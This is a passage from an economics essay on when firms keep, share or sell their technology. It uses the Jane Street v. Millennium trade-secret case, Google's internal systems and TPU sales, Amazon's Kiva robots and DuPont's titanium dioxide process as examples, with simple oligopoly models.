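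Neither condition fits the big trading firms well. They spread their risk over enormous numbers of trades, so any one edge adds little to their total risk, and they can borrow. In August 2026, shortly after its very bad July, Jane Street sold $14.6 billion of bonds paying between 7.3 and 8.1 percent a year, according to The DESK's *Jane Street launches giant bond issuance*. Most of the money replaced older debt. Those rates are high for a large company, but lenders get only interest, not the firm's models. When Jane Street wanted less risk after July, it reduced its positions, which a firm can also do without revealing what it knows.

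The firm's employees do fit the conditions. A trader may know a strategy that makes hundreds of millions of dollars a year but have far too little capital to run it. The obvious way for that trader to profit is to take the strategy to a firm that has the capital, whether or not the law allows it.

### Jane Street v. Millennium

In 2024, Jane Street sued two of its former traders and their new employer, the hedge fund firm Millennium Management, accusing them of stealing a trade secret. Millennium managed more than $60 billion of clients' money.

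According to Jane Street's *Amended Complaint* (2024), the firm assigned programmers and traders in 2018 to study a market whose name is blacked out in the filing. They found a pattern that colleagues at first refused to believe. The resulting trades made modest profits for several years. In 2023 the team made deliberately costly trades to test whether the pattern was real, then used the results to predict the market and decide when to trade. The team grew from five people to about 25. Claims Journal reported that a court hearing revealed the strategy had made $1 billion in 2023. That was about a tenth of Jane Street's trading revenue for the year, which was $10.6 billion according to The Star's *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul* (2024).

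Douglas Schadewald, who ran an options desk, resigned on February 5, 2024. Daniel Spottiswood, who had reported to him and run the strategy day to day, resigned on February 23, and both went to Millennium. In March, Jane Street's profit from the strategy fell by more than 50 percent. Its broker also stopped processing its orders twice that month, which had never happened with this strategy. Jane Street alleged that a new customer making the same kind of trades had pushed the broker past its limits, and inferred that the customer was Millennium.

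The reported fall is close to the 56 percent in Cournot's model when one equal rival enters, but other assumptions about how two firms compete give similar numbers. In a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle, for example, dealers set prices knowing that some orders come from informed traders. If n such traders share the same information, their combined profit is proportional to √n/(n + 1), so a second trader lowers the total by 6 percent and the first trader's own profit by 53 percent.

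| What happens when one equal rival enters | Combined profit | Fall in the first firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| The firms split the old profit | Unchanged | 50% |
| Kyle's model | Down 6% | 53% |
| Cournot's model | Down 11% | 56% |
| The firms outbid each other | Nearly gone | Nearly 100% |

The figure of "more than fifty percent" fits both the second and third rows, and hardly rules out the first. It is also one month's result for a strategy whose profits had been rising steeply, and the plaintiff chose it. A month that was bad for some other reason could have produced the same figure.

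In a statement covered in BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024), Schadewald said the two traders had earned about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April and couldn't possibly have cost Jane Street the more than $150 million it claimed to have lost. He added that Millennium limited how much his team could lose in a day, while Jane Street took extreme risks that could explain its losses.

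This is a good argument, because in Cournot's model an equal rival earns 80 cents for every dollar the first firm loses. A loss of $150 million therefore implies that Millennium made about $120 million, 30 times the profit reported. Fierce bidding could explain the gap, since a rival that bids up prices can cost the first firm a lot while making little itself. But no public evidence shows that this happened, and a small new team with tight loss limits doesn't look much like the equal rival in the model.

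Later results also weaken Jane Street's case. Its Indian options team had its best results ever in the months after the traders left, according to a defence motion described in Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024). Indian options trading was growing very fast, so Jane Street could have set a record and still earned less than it would have without a rival. But the results still suggest that whatever happened in March did no lasting harm.

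The two sides also disagreed about whether there was a secret. Schadewald and Spottiswood said they had built the Indian business with experience and skill, and that Jane Street's description of the strategy would cover any options trading in India. Jane Street cited a text message Schadewald sent before moving, in which he mocked Millennium's traders because "they all do the same dumb strategies". The firm argued that those traders would already have been using the Indian strategy if it had been common knowledge.

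Judge Paul Engelmayer refused to stop the two men from trading during the case and initially doubted that Jane Street had identified a protectable secret. He later threw out counterclaims that Jane Street had sued in bad faith. The parties settled on undisclosed terms in December 2024, before any court had decided who was right, and both traders stayed at Millennium.

The lawsuit revealed part of what it was meant to protect. At an early hearing, Jane Street's lawyer worried that even naming the country would let others start "picking apart" the strategy. The defendants' lawyers then let slip that it was India. The $1 billion figure also came out, so other trading firms learned how much money there was to find. The figure also drew attention in India, where many small investors were losing money on options and where the securities regulator later issued an order against Jane Street. The court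 had separately ordered the firm to describe its strategy in more detail and share the description with its former traders. The Fashion Law's *The $1B Jane Street Clash Shows the High Stakes of Intangible Assets* (2025) illustrates how an owner who sues over a secret has to explain to others what it wants to keep from them, which is a version of the problem Arrow described for an owner who tries to sell one.

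### Keeping employees from taking an edge with them

Trading firms try to avoid court by making it hard for employees to take secrets with them when they leave. Everyone at Jane Street signs a confidentiality agreement that continues after the job ends. Schadewald's covered the firm's algorithms, the products it traded, its methods and its profits, including anything he kept only in his memory. It excluded general skills and knowledge, which is what he later said he was using at Millennium. When a trader has spent five years in one market, it is hard to tell general knowledge from the firm's secrets.

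The firm also restricts who can see sensitive data and code. According to Jane Street, the two traders had themselves urged more secrecy. Schadewald suggested leaving the strategy's profits out of the firm's internal records, because such large numbers might make colleagues curious. Spottiswood advised against letting interns work on it.

Restrictions like these have a cost. Jane Street credits its success partly to employees sharing ideas freely, much as Renaissance does with its single trading system. Millennium divides its traders into semi-independent teams, which it calls pods, that don't share strategies with each other. A trader who leaves a pod can take less with him, but the other pods also learn less while he is there. (Jane Street alleged a worse motive, that pods let Millennium profit from other firms' secrets while claiming not to know about them.)

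Many trading firms also use non-compete agreements, which forbid departing employees to work for a rival for some time. Firms often keep paying them while they wait, an arrangement called garden leave. The wait protects the firm's edge because most edges lose value with age. If the profit from a strategy halves every six months, a trader who waits a year brings the next employer a strategy that earns a quarter of what it did when he left. Jane Street doesn't usually require non-competes, but it complained that traders normally take some time off between firms and that these two had started at Millennium almost immediately.

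High pay is the friendliest way to keep people. Jane Street paid its staff $9.38 billion in 2025, an average of $2.68 million each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026). The total was about a quarter of its trading revenue. The firm already paid very well in early 2024, but Schadewald and Spottiswood said they left largely because they were unhappy with their pay.

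Even generous pay may fail to keep a strategy from reaching a rival. If a strategy earns $1 billion a year, an equal rival in Cournot's model would reduce the owner's profit by $556 million a year and earn $444 million itself. The owner has more to lose than the rival has to gain, so it could outbid the rival for any single trader. But if 25 people know the strategy and any of them could take it elsewhere, the owner has to keep all of them, and could spend at most $22 million a year on each. A rival that needs only two of them could offer each up to $222 million. Real offers would be far lower, since a newcomer rarely matches the original and the rival may lose its profit in court. The owner would still have to pay everyone who knows the strategy while the rival pays only a few, and this disadvantage grows with each person who learns it.

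Renaissance had faced the same problem with the same competitor years earlier. It sued, alleging that two former employees had used its secret algorithms to build an automated share-trading system for Millennium. In 2007 Millennium paid Renaissance $20 million and fired the two men, according to Cravath's *Renaissance Technologies Corp. Settles Trade Secrets Dispute* (2009), an account by Renaissance's own lawyers. The men settled confidentially in 2008. The $20 million was little more than Medallion made on an average trading day at the time, so the firings were probably worth more to Renaissance than the money.

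Such cases have become more common. Claims Journal reported that Citadel Securities sued two former employees in 2023, alleging that they took confidential strategies while setting up a high-frequency cryptocurrency trading firm. The brokerage BTIG has accused a rival, StoneX, of stealing code for automated trading. Most earlier trade-secret suits on Wall Street were about client lists and business plans.

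### What the firms sell or give away

Trading firms do share some of their technology. Jane Street writes most of its software in OCaml, a programming language that few other companies use, and for years it has published many of its OCaml tools for free. The tools could make it easier for a rival to write programs, but they contain no forecasts and wouldn't help it decide what to trade, so Jane Street loses almost none of its trading profit by sharing them. It also benefits because some programmers who already know its tools apply for jobs there.

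The firms also sell the results of their models, one trade at a time. A pension fund that wants to sell several hundred bonds at once can ask Jane Street for a single price for the whole basket. The Star reported in 2024 that Jane Street had carried out about $179 billion of such bond trades, in baskets worth between $10 million and $1 billion. The customer gets a quick sale and learns what Jane Street would pay for those bonds, but not how Jane Street worked out the price, which is out of date by the next day.

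This is indirect sale, and it is safer for a trading firm than it was for Renaissance. Medallion's outside investors took a share of a limited profit, whereas a customer who sells the firm a basket of bonds uses some of its capital but brings new business, on which the firm earns a margin. The firm also learns who wants to sell what, which improves its next estimate. Citadel Securities has been expanding its client services in the same way, according to Hedgeweek.

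Sen attributed Jane Street's gains in market share to pricing tools that it had built over 25 years. If Jane Street sold those tools, a rival market maker could use them to offer the pension fund a slightly better price on every basket, and Jane Street would have to match it or lose the trade. The asset manager BlackRock does sell Aladdin, the system on which it runs its own portfolios, but customers use Aladdin to measure risk and track investments, not to predict which bond is about to go up.

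## Google's internal computing systems: kept, copied, then sold

For years, Google used its internal computing systems mainly to run search, email and advertising more cheaply. Unlike a trading edge, the systems earned no money by themselves. Other companies built their own versions, some based on papers Google had published, and Google now rents out or sells much of what it once kept to itself.

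### What the systems do

To rank web pages, Google has to know which pages link to which, and no single computer can hold a copy of the web. MapReduce, which Google began using in 2003, spreads this kind of work over thousands of cheap machines. A programmer writes two short pieces of code. The first reads a page and lists the sites it links to. MapReduce then gathers all the entries for each site on one machine, where the second piece of code counts them. If a machine breaks, MapReduce redoes its work on another. Jeffrey Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, the Google engineers who wrote MapReduce, reported in 2004 that using it for one stage of the search index had cut that stage's code from about 3,800 lines to 700.

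Bigtable is a database for tables too large for one machine, such as a copy of every web page. It splits a table into blocks of rows and moves blocks to other machines when one fills up or fails. The original version could guarantee a change to only one row at a time. This made it awkward for handling money, because moving a dollar between two accounts changes two rows.

Spanner, a later database, can change many rows in a single step, even if the rows are stored on different continents. This is hard because the clocks in two data centres may disagree about which change came first. Google installed atomic clocks and GPS receivers to keep the possible error to a few milliseconds, and Spanner waits out that error before it confirms a change. Its first big user was Google's advertising business, which had kept its data in an ordinary database that engineers split by hand across many machines.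 The last such split had taken more than two years, according to the engineers who built Spanner.

Google's Borg system decides which machine runs which program. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how Borg starts hundreds of thousands of jobs, restarts the ones that fail and helps one person look after tens of thousands of machines. MapReduce and Bigtable both run on Borg.

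### What Borg saved

A search service might reserve ten processors for its busiest minute and use four of them for the rest of the day. Many companies leave the other six idle and run background jobs, such as rebuilding an index, on separate machines. Borg runs background jobs on the six idle processors and stops them when the search service needs the capacity.

To find out how much this saved, Verma and colleagues took a snapshot of 15 of Google's cells, the groups of machines that Borg manages as units. A typical cell had about 10,000 machines. In a simulation, they removed machines at random until the work no longer fit, which gave the smallest cell that could hold it. They then repeated the test under less flexible policies.

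| Policy | Extra capacity needed |
|---|---|
| Separate user-facing work from background work | 20–30% in the median cell |
| Give each of the largest users its own cells | 20–150% |
| Round each request up to a standard size | 30–50% in the median cell |

Work that just fits on 10,000 shared machines would therefore need 12,000 to 13,000 if Google kept the two kinds of work separate. Sharing slows programs down, by about 3 percent in one comparison, but this loss is far smaller than the saving. These are Google's own simulations, and they compare Borg with less efficient versions of itself, not with another company's data centre. Still, many other organizations did separate the two kinds of work, so the first row is a fair guess at what Google gained over them. Verma and colleagues wrote that raising utilization by a few percentage points could save millions of dollars.

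Some of these savings would have been hard to sell. Cloud companies rent out machines in standard sizes, the policy in the last row. Sharing machines also requires some trust in the programs running on them. Google ran most of its own work without virtual machines, a protective layer that lets each program run as if it had a computer to itself, because it wanted to avoid their overhead. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes*, a 2016 article by Google engineers, explains that a cloud provider needs such a layer because some of its customers may be malicious.

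### The first TPU

Google's engineers had discussed special-purpose chips since 2006 but decided against them, because the few programs that could use such chips could run almost for free on spare capacity in the data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) notes that "it's hard to improve on free". The engineers changed their minds in 2013, when Google projected that its data centres would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google designed, built and installed its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), in 15 months.

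A neural network, the kind of program that recognizes speech, spends most of its time multiplying and adding. The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 small multipliers. Numbers moved from one multiplier to the next without going back to memory, which saved energy. The chip used short whole numbers instead of long decimals and left out most of the circuitry that lets an ordinary processor do many kinds of tasks. It could run trained networks but not train them, so Google still bought graphics chips (GPUs) for training.

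| | Intel Haswell processor | Nvidia K80 GPU | First TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion operations a second | 2.6 | 2.8 | 92 |
| Power when busy, watts per chip | 145 | 98 | 40 |

On six programs that made up 95 percent of Google's work of this kind, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the other two chips and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. A server with four TPUs drew 384 watts when busy, and one with two Haswell processors drew 455 watts. By those figures, one TPU server could do the work of 30 to 60 ordinary servers and use less electricity than one of them. If the servers cost about the same, Google would have needed 2 to 3 percent more servers for voice search, rather than twice as many.

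The comparison somewhat favors the TPU. Jouppi and colleagues compared it with chips that Google could have installed in 2015, left out some newer Nvidia chips because they lacked error-correcting memory, and ran the K80 with its speed boost turned off. Nvidia replied in 2017 that its P40 was about twice as fast as the TPU in one test, but the P40 was released in 2016, and Google had needed the chips in 2015.

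### Why Google kept them

Advertising brought in about 99 percent of Google's revenue in 2005. Google could turn cheaper computing into profit immediately by answering more searches and showing more advertisements. It also had no staff to sell or support computing systems. Its rivals in search, mainly Yahoo and Microsoft, would have been obvious customers and could have used Google's systems to run their search engines more cheaply.

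This is rent dissipation again, but it is weaker than in the earlier examples because the technology cuts costs and rivals can already compete without it. Suppose Google and one rival sell the same product in Cournot's model, with the price again equal to 1 − Q. Google produces at no cost and the rival pays c per unit, so Google earns ((1 + c)/3)² and the rival earns ((1 − 2c)/3)². If Google shares its systems, each earns 0.111.

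| Rival's cost per unit (c) | What Google loses by sharing | What the rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.077 | 0.093 |
| 0.4 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.111 |

At a cost of 0.5, the rival cannot compete at all, and Google, as sole owner, refuses every price. Below 0.4, the rival gains more than Google loses, so some price suits both. Machines are only part of what a search engine costs, so Google's real advantage was probably closer to the top of the table than the bottom. The model suggests that fear of rivals was not enough by itself to rule out a sale, although search engines do not compete exactly like this, since searching is free and people choose partly on quality.

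The practical difficulties were probably at least as important. Bigtable stored its data in another Google system, the Google File System, and both ran on Borg. A customer who wanted one would have needed the others, unless Google rewrote it. By 2015 Google's staff had written tens of millions of lines of instructions for Borg in a language used nowhere else. Google would have had to do a great deal of work before it could sell these systems, and its engineers could earn more for the company by improving search.

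### Papers without code

Google published papers explaining the designs of the Google File System in 2003, MapReduce in 2004 and Bigtable in 2006, but it did not release the code. The papers brought Google prestige and presumably helped it hire. Publishing them may have seemed to carry little risk when no other company worked on the same scale.

Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella, who were building a free search engine, used the papers to write their own file system and their own version of MapReduce. In 2006 this code became Hadoop, which anyone could download and change. Yahoo, Google's main rival in search, hired Cutting that year and put a team of engineers on Hadoop, so it had a version of Google's methods without paying Google for them. HBase, a free database modelled on Bigtable, followed in 2007.

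Hadoop became the industry's standard, and companies such as Cloudera and Databricks built their businesses on it and its successors. Google's own systems did similar work but were incompatible with Hadoop, so a program written for Hadoop would not run on Google's MapReduce, and an engineer who knew one had to learn the other.

In 2015, Google finally offered Bigtable to outside customers as a cloud service. It made the service accept commands written for HBase, a copy of Bigtable, because most potential customers already knew HBase.

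### The cost of being different

In *Diseconomies of Scale at Google*, former Google engineer Matt Rickard describes how this isolation hurt the company. He writes that almost everything works differently there, including how engineers build software, search code and run jobs. New staff take longer to become useful, and the time keeps growing. Outside software does not work with the internal systems, so Google's engineers have to match every outside improvement themselves. Some good engineers may also prefer an employer where they learn skills they can use elsewhere. Rickard thinks Google technology that was once years ahead of the industry is now only months ahead.

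This is one engineer's opinion, without figures, but a hypothetical example suggests that such costs can be serious. If a company hires 10,000 engineers a year at $300,000 each, and each needs three extra months to learn its unusual tools, it loses $750 million a year. If it spends $5 billion a year on machines, a system like Borg saves it $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so the lost time would cancel half to three-quarters of the savings. That share would grow as outside tools improved, since the internal savings would stay roughly the same.

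Google's own engineers had complaints too. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* describes the tools around Borg as a mixed, improvised collection with several configuration languages. Google tried to replace Borg with a cleaner system, Omega, but ended up moving many of Omega's ideas into Borg and keeping Borg as its main system.

The one advantage of isolation for an employer is that employees find it harder to leave when no other firm wants their skills. A firm can get some of this benefit with fewer drawbacks by publishing its unusual tools, as Jane Street does.

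### Releasing Kubernetes

In 2013 a few engineers in Google's cloud business, including Craig McLuckie, Joe Beda and Brendan Burns, proposed a version of Borg that anyone outside Google could use for free. Urs Hölzle, who ran Google's technical infrastructure, was not convinced at first. McLuckie later recalled Hölzle asking whether they really wanted to rebuild one of Google's most important competitive advantages, which the company did not even discuss in public, and then give away the code.

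The objection was reasonable, because Borg saved Google a lot of money and a free copy would help Amazon and Microsoft as much as anyone. But three things had changed since Google first kept Borg to itself.

Google had begun renting out virtual machines in 2012, well behind Amazon. A common way to run programs on any company's machines would make it easier for Amazon's customers to switch, and a market leader has much less reason to want that.

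Outsiders were also catching up. In 2013 a start-up called Docker had made containers popular. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run the same way on any machine. Somebody was going to write a popular system for managing large numbers of containers, and Google could either write it or adapt to someone else's later.

The third was Hadoop. Rickard writes that Google originally released Kubernetes and TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, to avoid a repeat of Hadoop.

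In June 2014, Google released Kubernetes, a new program built on the lessons of Borg and Omega, and kept the code of both older systems private. Google also designed it for a different user. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* explains that its main goal was to make complicated systems easier for developers to run, while still getting some of the savings from shared machines. Google could therefore give away the method without the version that ran its own data centres. Competitors adopted Kubernetes, and Amazon and Microsoft now sell it as a service, but Google did not have to support another company's standard.

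### Renting out databases and chips

Google rented out its other systems through the cloud: Bigtable from 2015, Spanner from 2017 and TPUs from 2018. Renting avoids much of the difficulty of selling a secret, because a customer can test whether Spanner is fast enough without seeing how it works or getting a copy of the code. Google also doesn't have to separate its systems from its data centres, because customers send their data there.

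Outsiders had been using Bigtable indirectly since 2008, when Google opened App Engine, a service for running websites. App Engine stored its customers' data in a database built on Bigtable. Google's cloud machines also ran on Borg. Google was thus selling the use of both systems indirectly, which took much less work than turning either into a product.

### Selling the chips themselves

Until 2026, Google's TPU customers mostly had to use Google's cloud. In April, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, talked of selling TPUs to AI laboratories, financial trading firms and others with very large calculations to run. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that the first systems reached customers' own data centres in the second quarter. Alphabet did not name the first recipients.

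The best-known buyers compete with Google in AI. In October 2025, Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million TPUs. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports from Anthropic's filing to go public that the company has agreed to $161.2 billion of five-year leases on TPU systems through Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips. Anthropic has separately committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). An unknown part of that is for TPUs.

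Meta now uses TPUs to run AI models for its products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs, according to a single unnamed person cited in *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*, but The Information could not learn the terms. Oracle will offer TPUs in its cloud from 2027, and Hale (2026), in *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*, says it will be the first rival cloud to do so.

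Google faced incompatibility here as well. Two of the most popular programs for running AI models worked on TPUs only through JAX, Google's software framework, while much of the industry used PyTorch, which Meta had created. In October 2026 Google announced versions that run most PyTorch models without the need to rewrite them, and Meta was using one of these versions.

Google says it sells TPUs to reach more customers. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* (2026) quotes Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, calling the move "an expansion of our total addressable market". Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, made the same point in October. Some customers want the machines in their own buildings or in another company's data centre, and Google could not serve them if it only rented out TPUs in its own cloud. Kurian also stressed that Google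 sells complete systems, with networking and software, so it earns more than the price of a chip.

This does not explain why Google would help Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models compete with its own Gemini. Part of the reason is surely that if Google refused, both could buy more chips from Nvidia or Amazon and would be only somewhat worse off. This is like the top row of the cost table, where the rival's disadvantage is small and a sale leaves both sides better off. In 2015, when Google's chip was 15 times as fast as the graphics chip it could have bought, a sale would have harmed Google far more.

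### What the sales bring in, and what limits them

Alphabet does not publish a figure for TPU sales. Google Cloud's revenue, which includes them, was $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth and that Google had over 100 significant TPU customers. Kurian added that growth was also very strong without those sales, and Ashkenazi had said in July that the vast majority of the revenue from existing sales agreements would come in 2027. So most of the growth so far has not come from selling chips.

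The cloud business has nevertheless removed Google's original reason for keeping its systems in-house. Google now has the salespeople, support staff and computing customers it lacked in 2005. Cloud supplied 24 percent of Alphabet's $127.6 billion of revenue in that quarter and 27 percent of its operating income, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Search still brought in about twice as much as Cloud.

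Supply is now the main limit on how much computing Google can sell. Alphabet expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, largely on data centres and equipment. In July it said it would also use other companies' capacity until it had built enough of its own. At the end of June, its cloud customers had signed contracts for $514 billion of future business, some of it for TPU systems.

While TPUs are scarce, each one Google sells leaves it with one fewer to use. Pichai told investors in July that Google's first priority was to allocate what it needs to "compete at the frontier" of AI development. Google would increase its sales only as far as supply and those needs allowed. In the same month, Ghoshal reported that Google was keeping most TPUs either for its own work or to rent out in its cloud. The next chip is worth more to Google if it keeps it than if it sells it, at least until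 its own model developers have what they need. Scarcity gave Google no such reason to keep Borg in-house, because it could copy Borg as often as it liked.

### How long each lead lasted

Google's lead times were much shorter than the periods for which it kept some of the systems to itself.

| System | In use at Google | Outside equivalent | Lead time | Google opened its own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
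| MapReduce | 2003 | Hadoop, 2006 | 3 years | 2015 (Dataflow, its successor) |
| Bigtable | 2005 | HBase, 2007 | 2 years | 2015 |
| Borg | 2005 or earlier | Mesos, about 2011 | At least 6 years | 2014 (Kubernetes, a new program) |
| Spanner | 2011 | CockroachDB, 2017 | 6 years | 2017 |
| TPU | 2015 | Nvidia's P40 and V100, 2016–2017 | 1–2 years | 2018 to rent, 2026 to buy |

These lead times are rough, and probably too short for the first two systems. Early Hadoop and HBase did the same job as Google's systems but were slower and less reliable, so Google stayed ahead for some years after they appeared. Whether a new Nvidia chip is equivalent to a TPU is also a matter of judgement, since each may be better at different work.

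Publishing seems to have shortened Google's lead. Hadoop appeared less than two years after the MapReduce paper, and HBase about one year after the Bigtable paper. Google published nothing detailed about Borg for a decade, and outsiders took longer to match it. But Spanner's lead lasted another five years after Google described the system in 2012, probably because it was hard to build and few companies needed a database that spanned continents.

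Secrecy did not fully protect Borg either. Mesos began as a university project at Berkeley, and Twitter developed it into a working system with the help of engineers who had used Borg at Google and missed it. Arrow described this kind of leak. The engineers did not need to take any code, because much of the secret was that such a system was possible and roughly what it did.

Bigtable is the clearest example of what Google gave up by waiting to sell its systems. Keeping it in-house denied it to everyone else for the first two years. For the next eight, other companies could use HBase for free, and Google earned no fees from them while its engineers became less familiar with the tools everyone else was learning.

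### What Google still keeps

Google has never released the code for its internal versions of the Bigtable and Spanner databases, or for Borg, which was still its main system for running programs in 2016. Cloud customers can use Bigtable and Spanner but can't run them on their own machines or change how they work. A company that buys a TPU system doesn't get the chip's design either, so it has to go back to Google for the next one.

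## Amazon's warehouse robots and DuPont's pigment process: technology withheld from direct competitors

Google could sell its chips to competing AI developers without much harm, partly because those developers had other suppliers. In 2012, retailers who wanted robots to fetch goods in their warehouses had only one supplier, Kiva Systems. Amazon bought Kiva that March for $775 million, and other retailers soon could no longer get its robots. Decades earlier, the chemical company DuPont had found a cheap way to make a white pigment and refused to license the method to other makers of the pigment. In both cases the likely buyers were the owner's direct competitors, so rent dissipation was a serious threat.

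### Shelves that come to the worker

Workers in an ordinary warehouse walk the aisles to collect the items in each order, but Kiva's robots bring the shelves to workers at a packing station. A low robot drives under a free-standing shelf, lifts it and carries it to the station. After the worker takes out the item, the robot returns the shelf to wherever it now fits best and fetches another. According to *The technology gap left by Amazon's acquisition of Kiva Systems* (Tobe, 2016), Kiva left the picking to people because robots were still bad at grasping objects of different shapes.

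The robots reportedly cut Amazon's costs, presumably those of running its warehouses, by up to 20 percent. Amazon said they let it store 40 percent more in the same space. Both figures appear in TechTarget's *How Amazon launched the warehouse robotics industry*, from about 2020.

A saving of that size is worth far more to a large retailer than to a small one. Suppose it costs $5 to pick and pack an order, and the robots save 20 percent, or $1. Not counting the cost of the robots, a retailer with a billion orders a year would recover Kiva's purchase price in just over nine months, while one with ten million would need more than 77 years. Amazon could therefore justify buying the whole company for its own use, but most of Kiva's other customers could justify buying only some robots.

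### How Amazon closed the supply

Kiva had many customers in 2012, both retailers and companies that store and ship goods for them. After Amazon bought Kiva, Kiva told customers it would keep selling its technology, but it soon became clear that Amazon was taking everything Kiva made. The first batch was 20,000 robots, according to *Amazon's Acquisition of Kiva Systems' Robots Leaves a Precarious Situation* (Bacidore, 2014).

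In March 2014 Amazon showed the Kiva robots at a trade fair in Atlanta and said it would make them available to selected partners. If it supplied any partners, it did so only briefly. The same year, Amazon told Quiet Logistics, which shipped orders for online shops, that it would have to stop using the robots when its contract ran out. In April 2015, by Tobe's account, Amazon stopped supporting Kiva's remaining customers and renamed the company Amazon Robotics.

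Amazon instead encouraged would-be users of the robots to let it store and ship their goods in its own warehouses. This indirect access to the robots may have suited a small merchant, but it was no use to a company like Quiet, whose whole business was storing and shipping goods for others.

Amazon may have needed every robot Kiva could build. That would explain why it stopped selling new ones, but it is a much weaker explanation for why Quiet had to give up robots it was already using. Amazon would also have had trouble keeping Kiva's customers if it had tried. Bacidore reported that other businesses did not want to finance a competitor by buying from it.

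### The companies that filled the gap

Bruce Welty, Quiet's chief executive, and his partner Michael Johnson could not find a replacement, so they founded Locus Robotics in 2015 to build their own. Locus robots carry items that workers have picked to a conveyor or packing station, so the workers walk less. The robots do not move shelves, and they can work with a warehouse's existing software.

Former Kiva executives founded 6 River Systems, which makes self-driving carts. By April 2016 it had raised $6 million, but it would not yet show even a photograph of its product at that year's trade fair. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, bought the company for $450 million in 2019.

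Others copied Kiva more closely. Tobe described the system made by GreyOrange, an Indian start-up, as strikingly similar to Kiva's, except that its robot was square rather than round. By 2016 GreyOrange had more than 300 employees and was supplying Flipkart, one of India's largest online retailers. Swisslog, an established maker of warehouse equipment, also had a robot that carried shelves, but it followed white lines painted on the floor and was on sale only in Europe.

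Amazon's purchase left a group of customers who knew that the robots worked but had nowhere to buy them, which is an excellent market for a start-up. Keith Shaw, who follows the robotics industry, told TechTarget that "the entire autonomous robot sector was formed because of that purchase". This is an overstatement, since Swisslog and several other companies in the field already existed.

### What Amazon gained, and for how long

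Amazon kept robots like Kiva's out of most competitors' reach for three or four years. The gap was shorter for retailers that already had Kiva robots, because they could keep using them for part of that time. It was longer for some other companies because the first replacements were often less capable.

Amazon's lead in using robots has lasted much longer. Around 2020 it had more than 200,000, and an analyst at ABI Research estimated that nearly half of the world's mobile robots were in its warehouses. Amazon reported more than 520,000 in 2022. It deployed its millionth in June 2025 (The Robot Report, *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot*, 2025), and in its April 2026 letter to shareholders it again put the number at over one million.

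By then competitors could buy robots from several suppliers, so the withdrawal of Kiva explains little of the difference. Amazon had enough orders to keep a million robots busy and enough money to build them. A fleet that large also makes each improvement more valuable. In 2025 Amazon introduced software that it said would improve the fleet's travel time by 10 percent. If robots spent all their working time travelling, a 10 percent cut would be like adding about 110,000 robots to Amazon's fleet, but only about 550 to a competitor's fleet of 5,000.

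Owning Kiva therefore helped Amazon a great deal, because it secured Amazon's supply of robots and let Amazon direct the engineering. Refusing to sell the robots to other companies helped less. Amazon gave up the income from Kiva's other customers, and those customers and some of Kiva's former executives then had a reason to start competing suppliers. If Kiva had kept selling, it might have remained the main supplier to Amazon's competitors, and Amazon would have earned a margin on every robot they used.

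Amazon may sell robots again. In its 2026 letter, it said it would "explore" building robotic systems for other industrial and consumer customers wherever its scale gave it an advantage. GeekWire's *Not on a hunch Andy Jassy defends Amazon's $200B spending spree* described this as part of Amazon's habit of building something for itself and later offering it to others. But the letter named no product, price or date, so 14 years after the purchase Amazon had still not committed to selling its robots to outsiders.

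### A pigment that only DuPont could make from cheap ore

Titanium dioxide makes paint, paper and plastics white and opaque, and manufacturers have no good substitute for it. In the early 1970s American companies made it in three ways. The details come from *In the Matter of E. I. DuPont de Nemours & Company* (1980), a decision of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law.

| Process | Ore | Waste per ton of pigment | Who used it |
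|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfate | Low-grade ore or slag | About 3.5 tons | Several rivals, and one DuPont plant |
| Chloride with high-grade ore | Rutile, at least 90% titanium dioxide | About 0.5 tons | Several rivals, and one DuPont plant |
| Chloride with low-grade ore | Mixtures with 60–70% titanium dioxide | More than 0.5 tons | DuPont only |

In the sulfate process, a factory dissolves the ore in sulfuric acid, one batch at a time. In the chloride process, the ore reacts with chlorine and carbon to form titanium tetrachloride, which combines with oxygen to form the pigment. Chloride plants run continuously, so they gain more from being large.

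Making the chloride process work with low-grade ore was very hard. Hot chlorine corroded the equipment, and most of what DuPont had learned from small experimental units did not carry over to a full-sized plant. DuPont finished its first plant in 1948 but did not have a commercially useful process until about 1952. Its second plant, at New Johnsonville in Tennessee, opened in 1958 and took until 1963 to reach full efficiency. DuPont's share of the market fell to 15 percent during the 1950s, according to a 1979 article in Washington Monthly.

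For nearly two decades the process gave DuPont little advantage. Miners had found large deposits of rutile in Australia, and a plant using rutile was cheaper to build and gave a better return. DuPont itself built a rutile plant in 1964.

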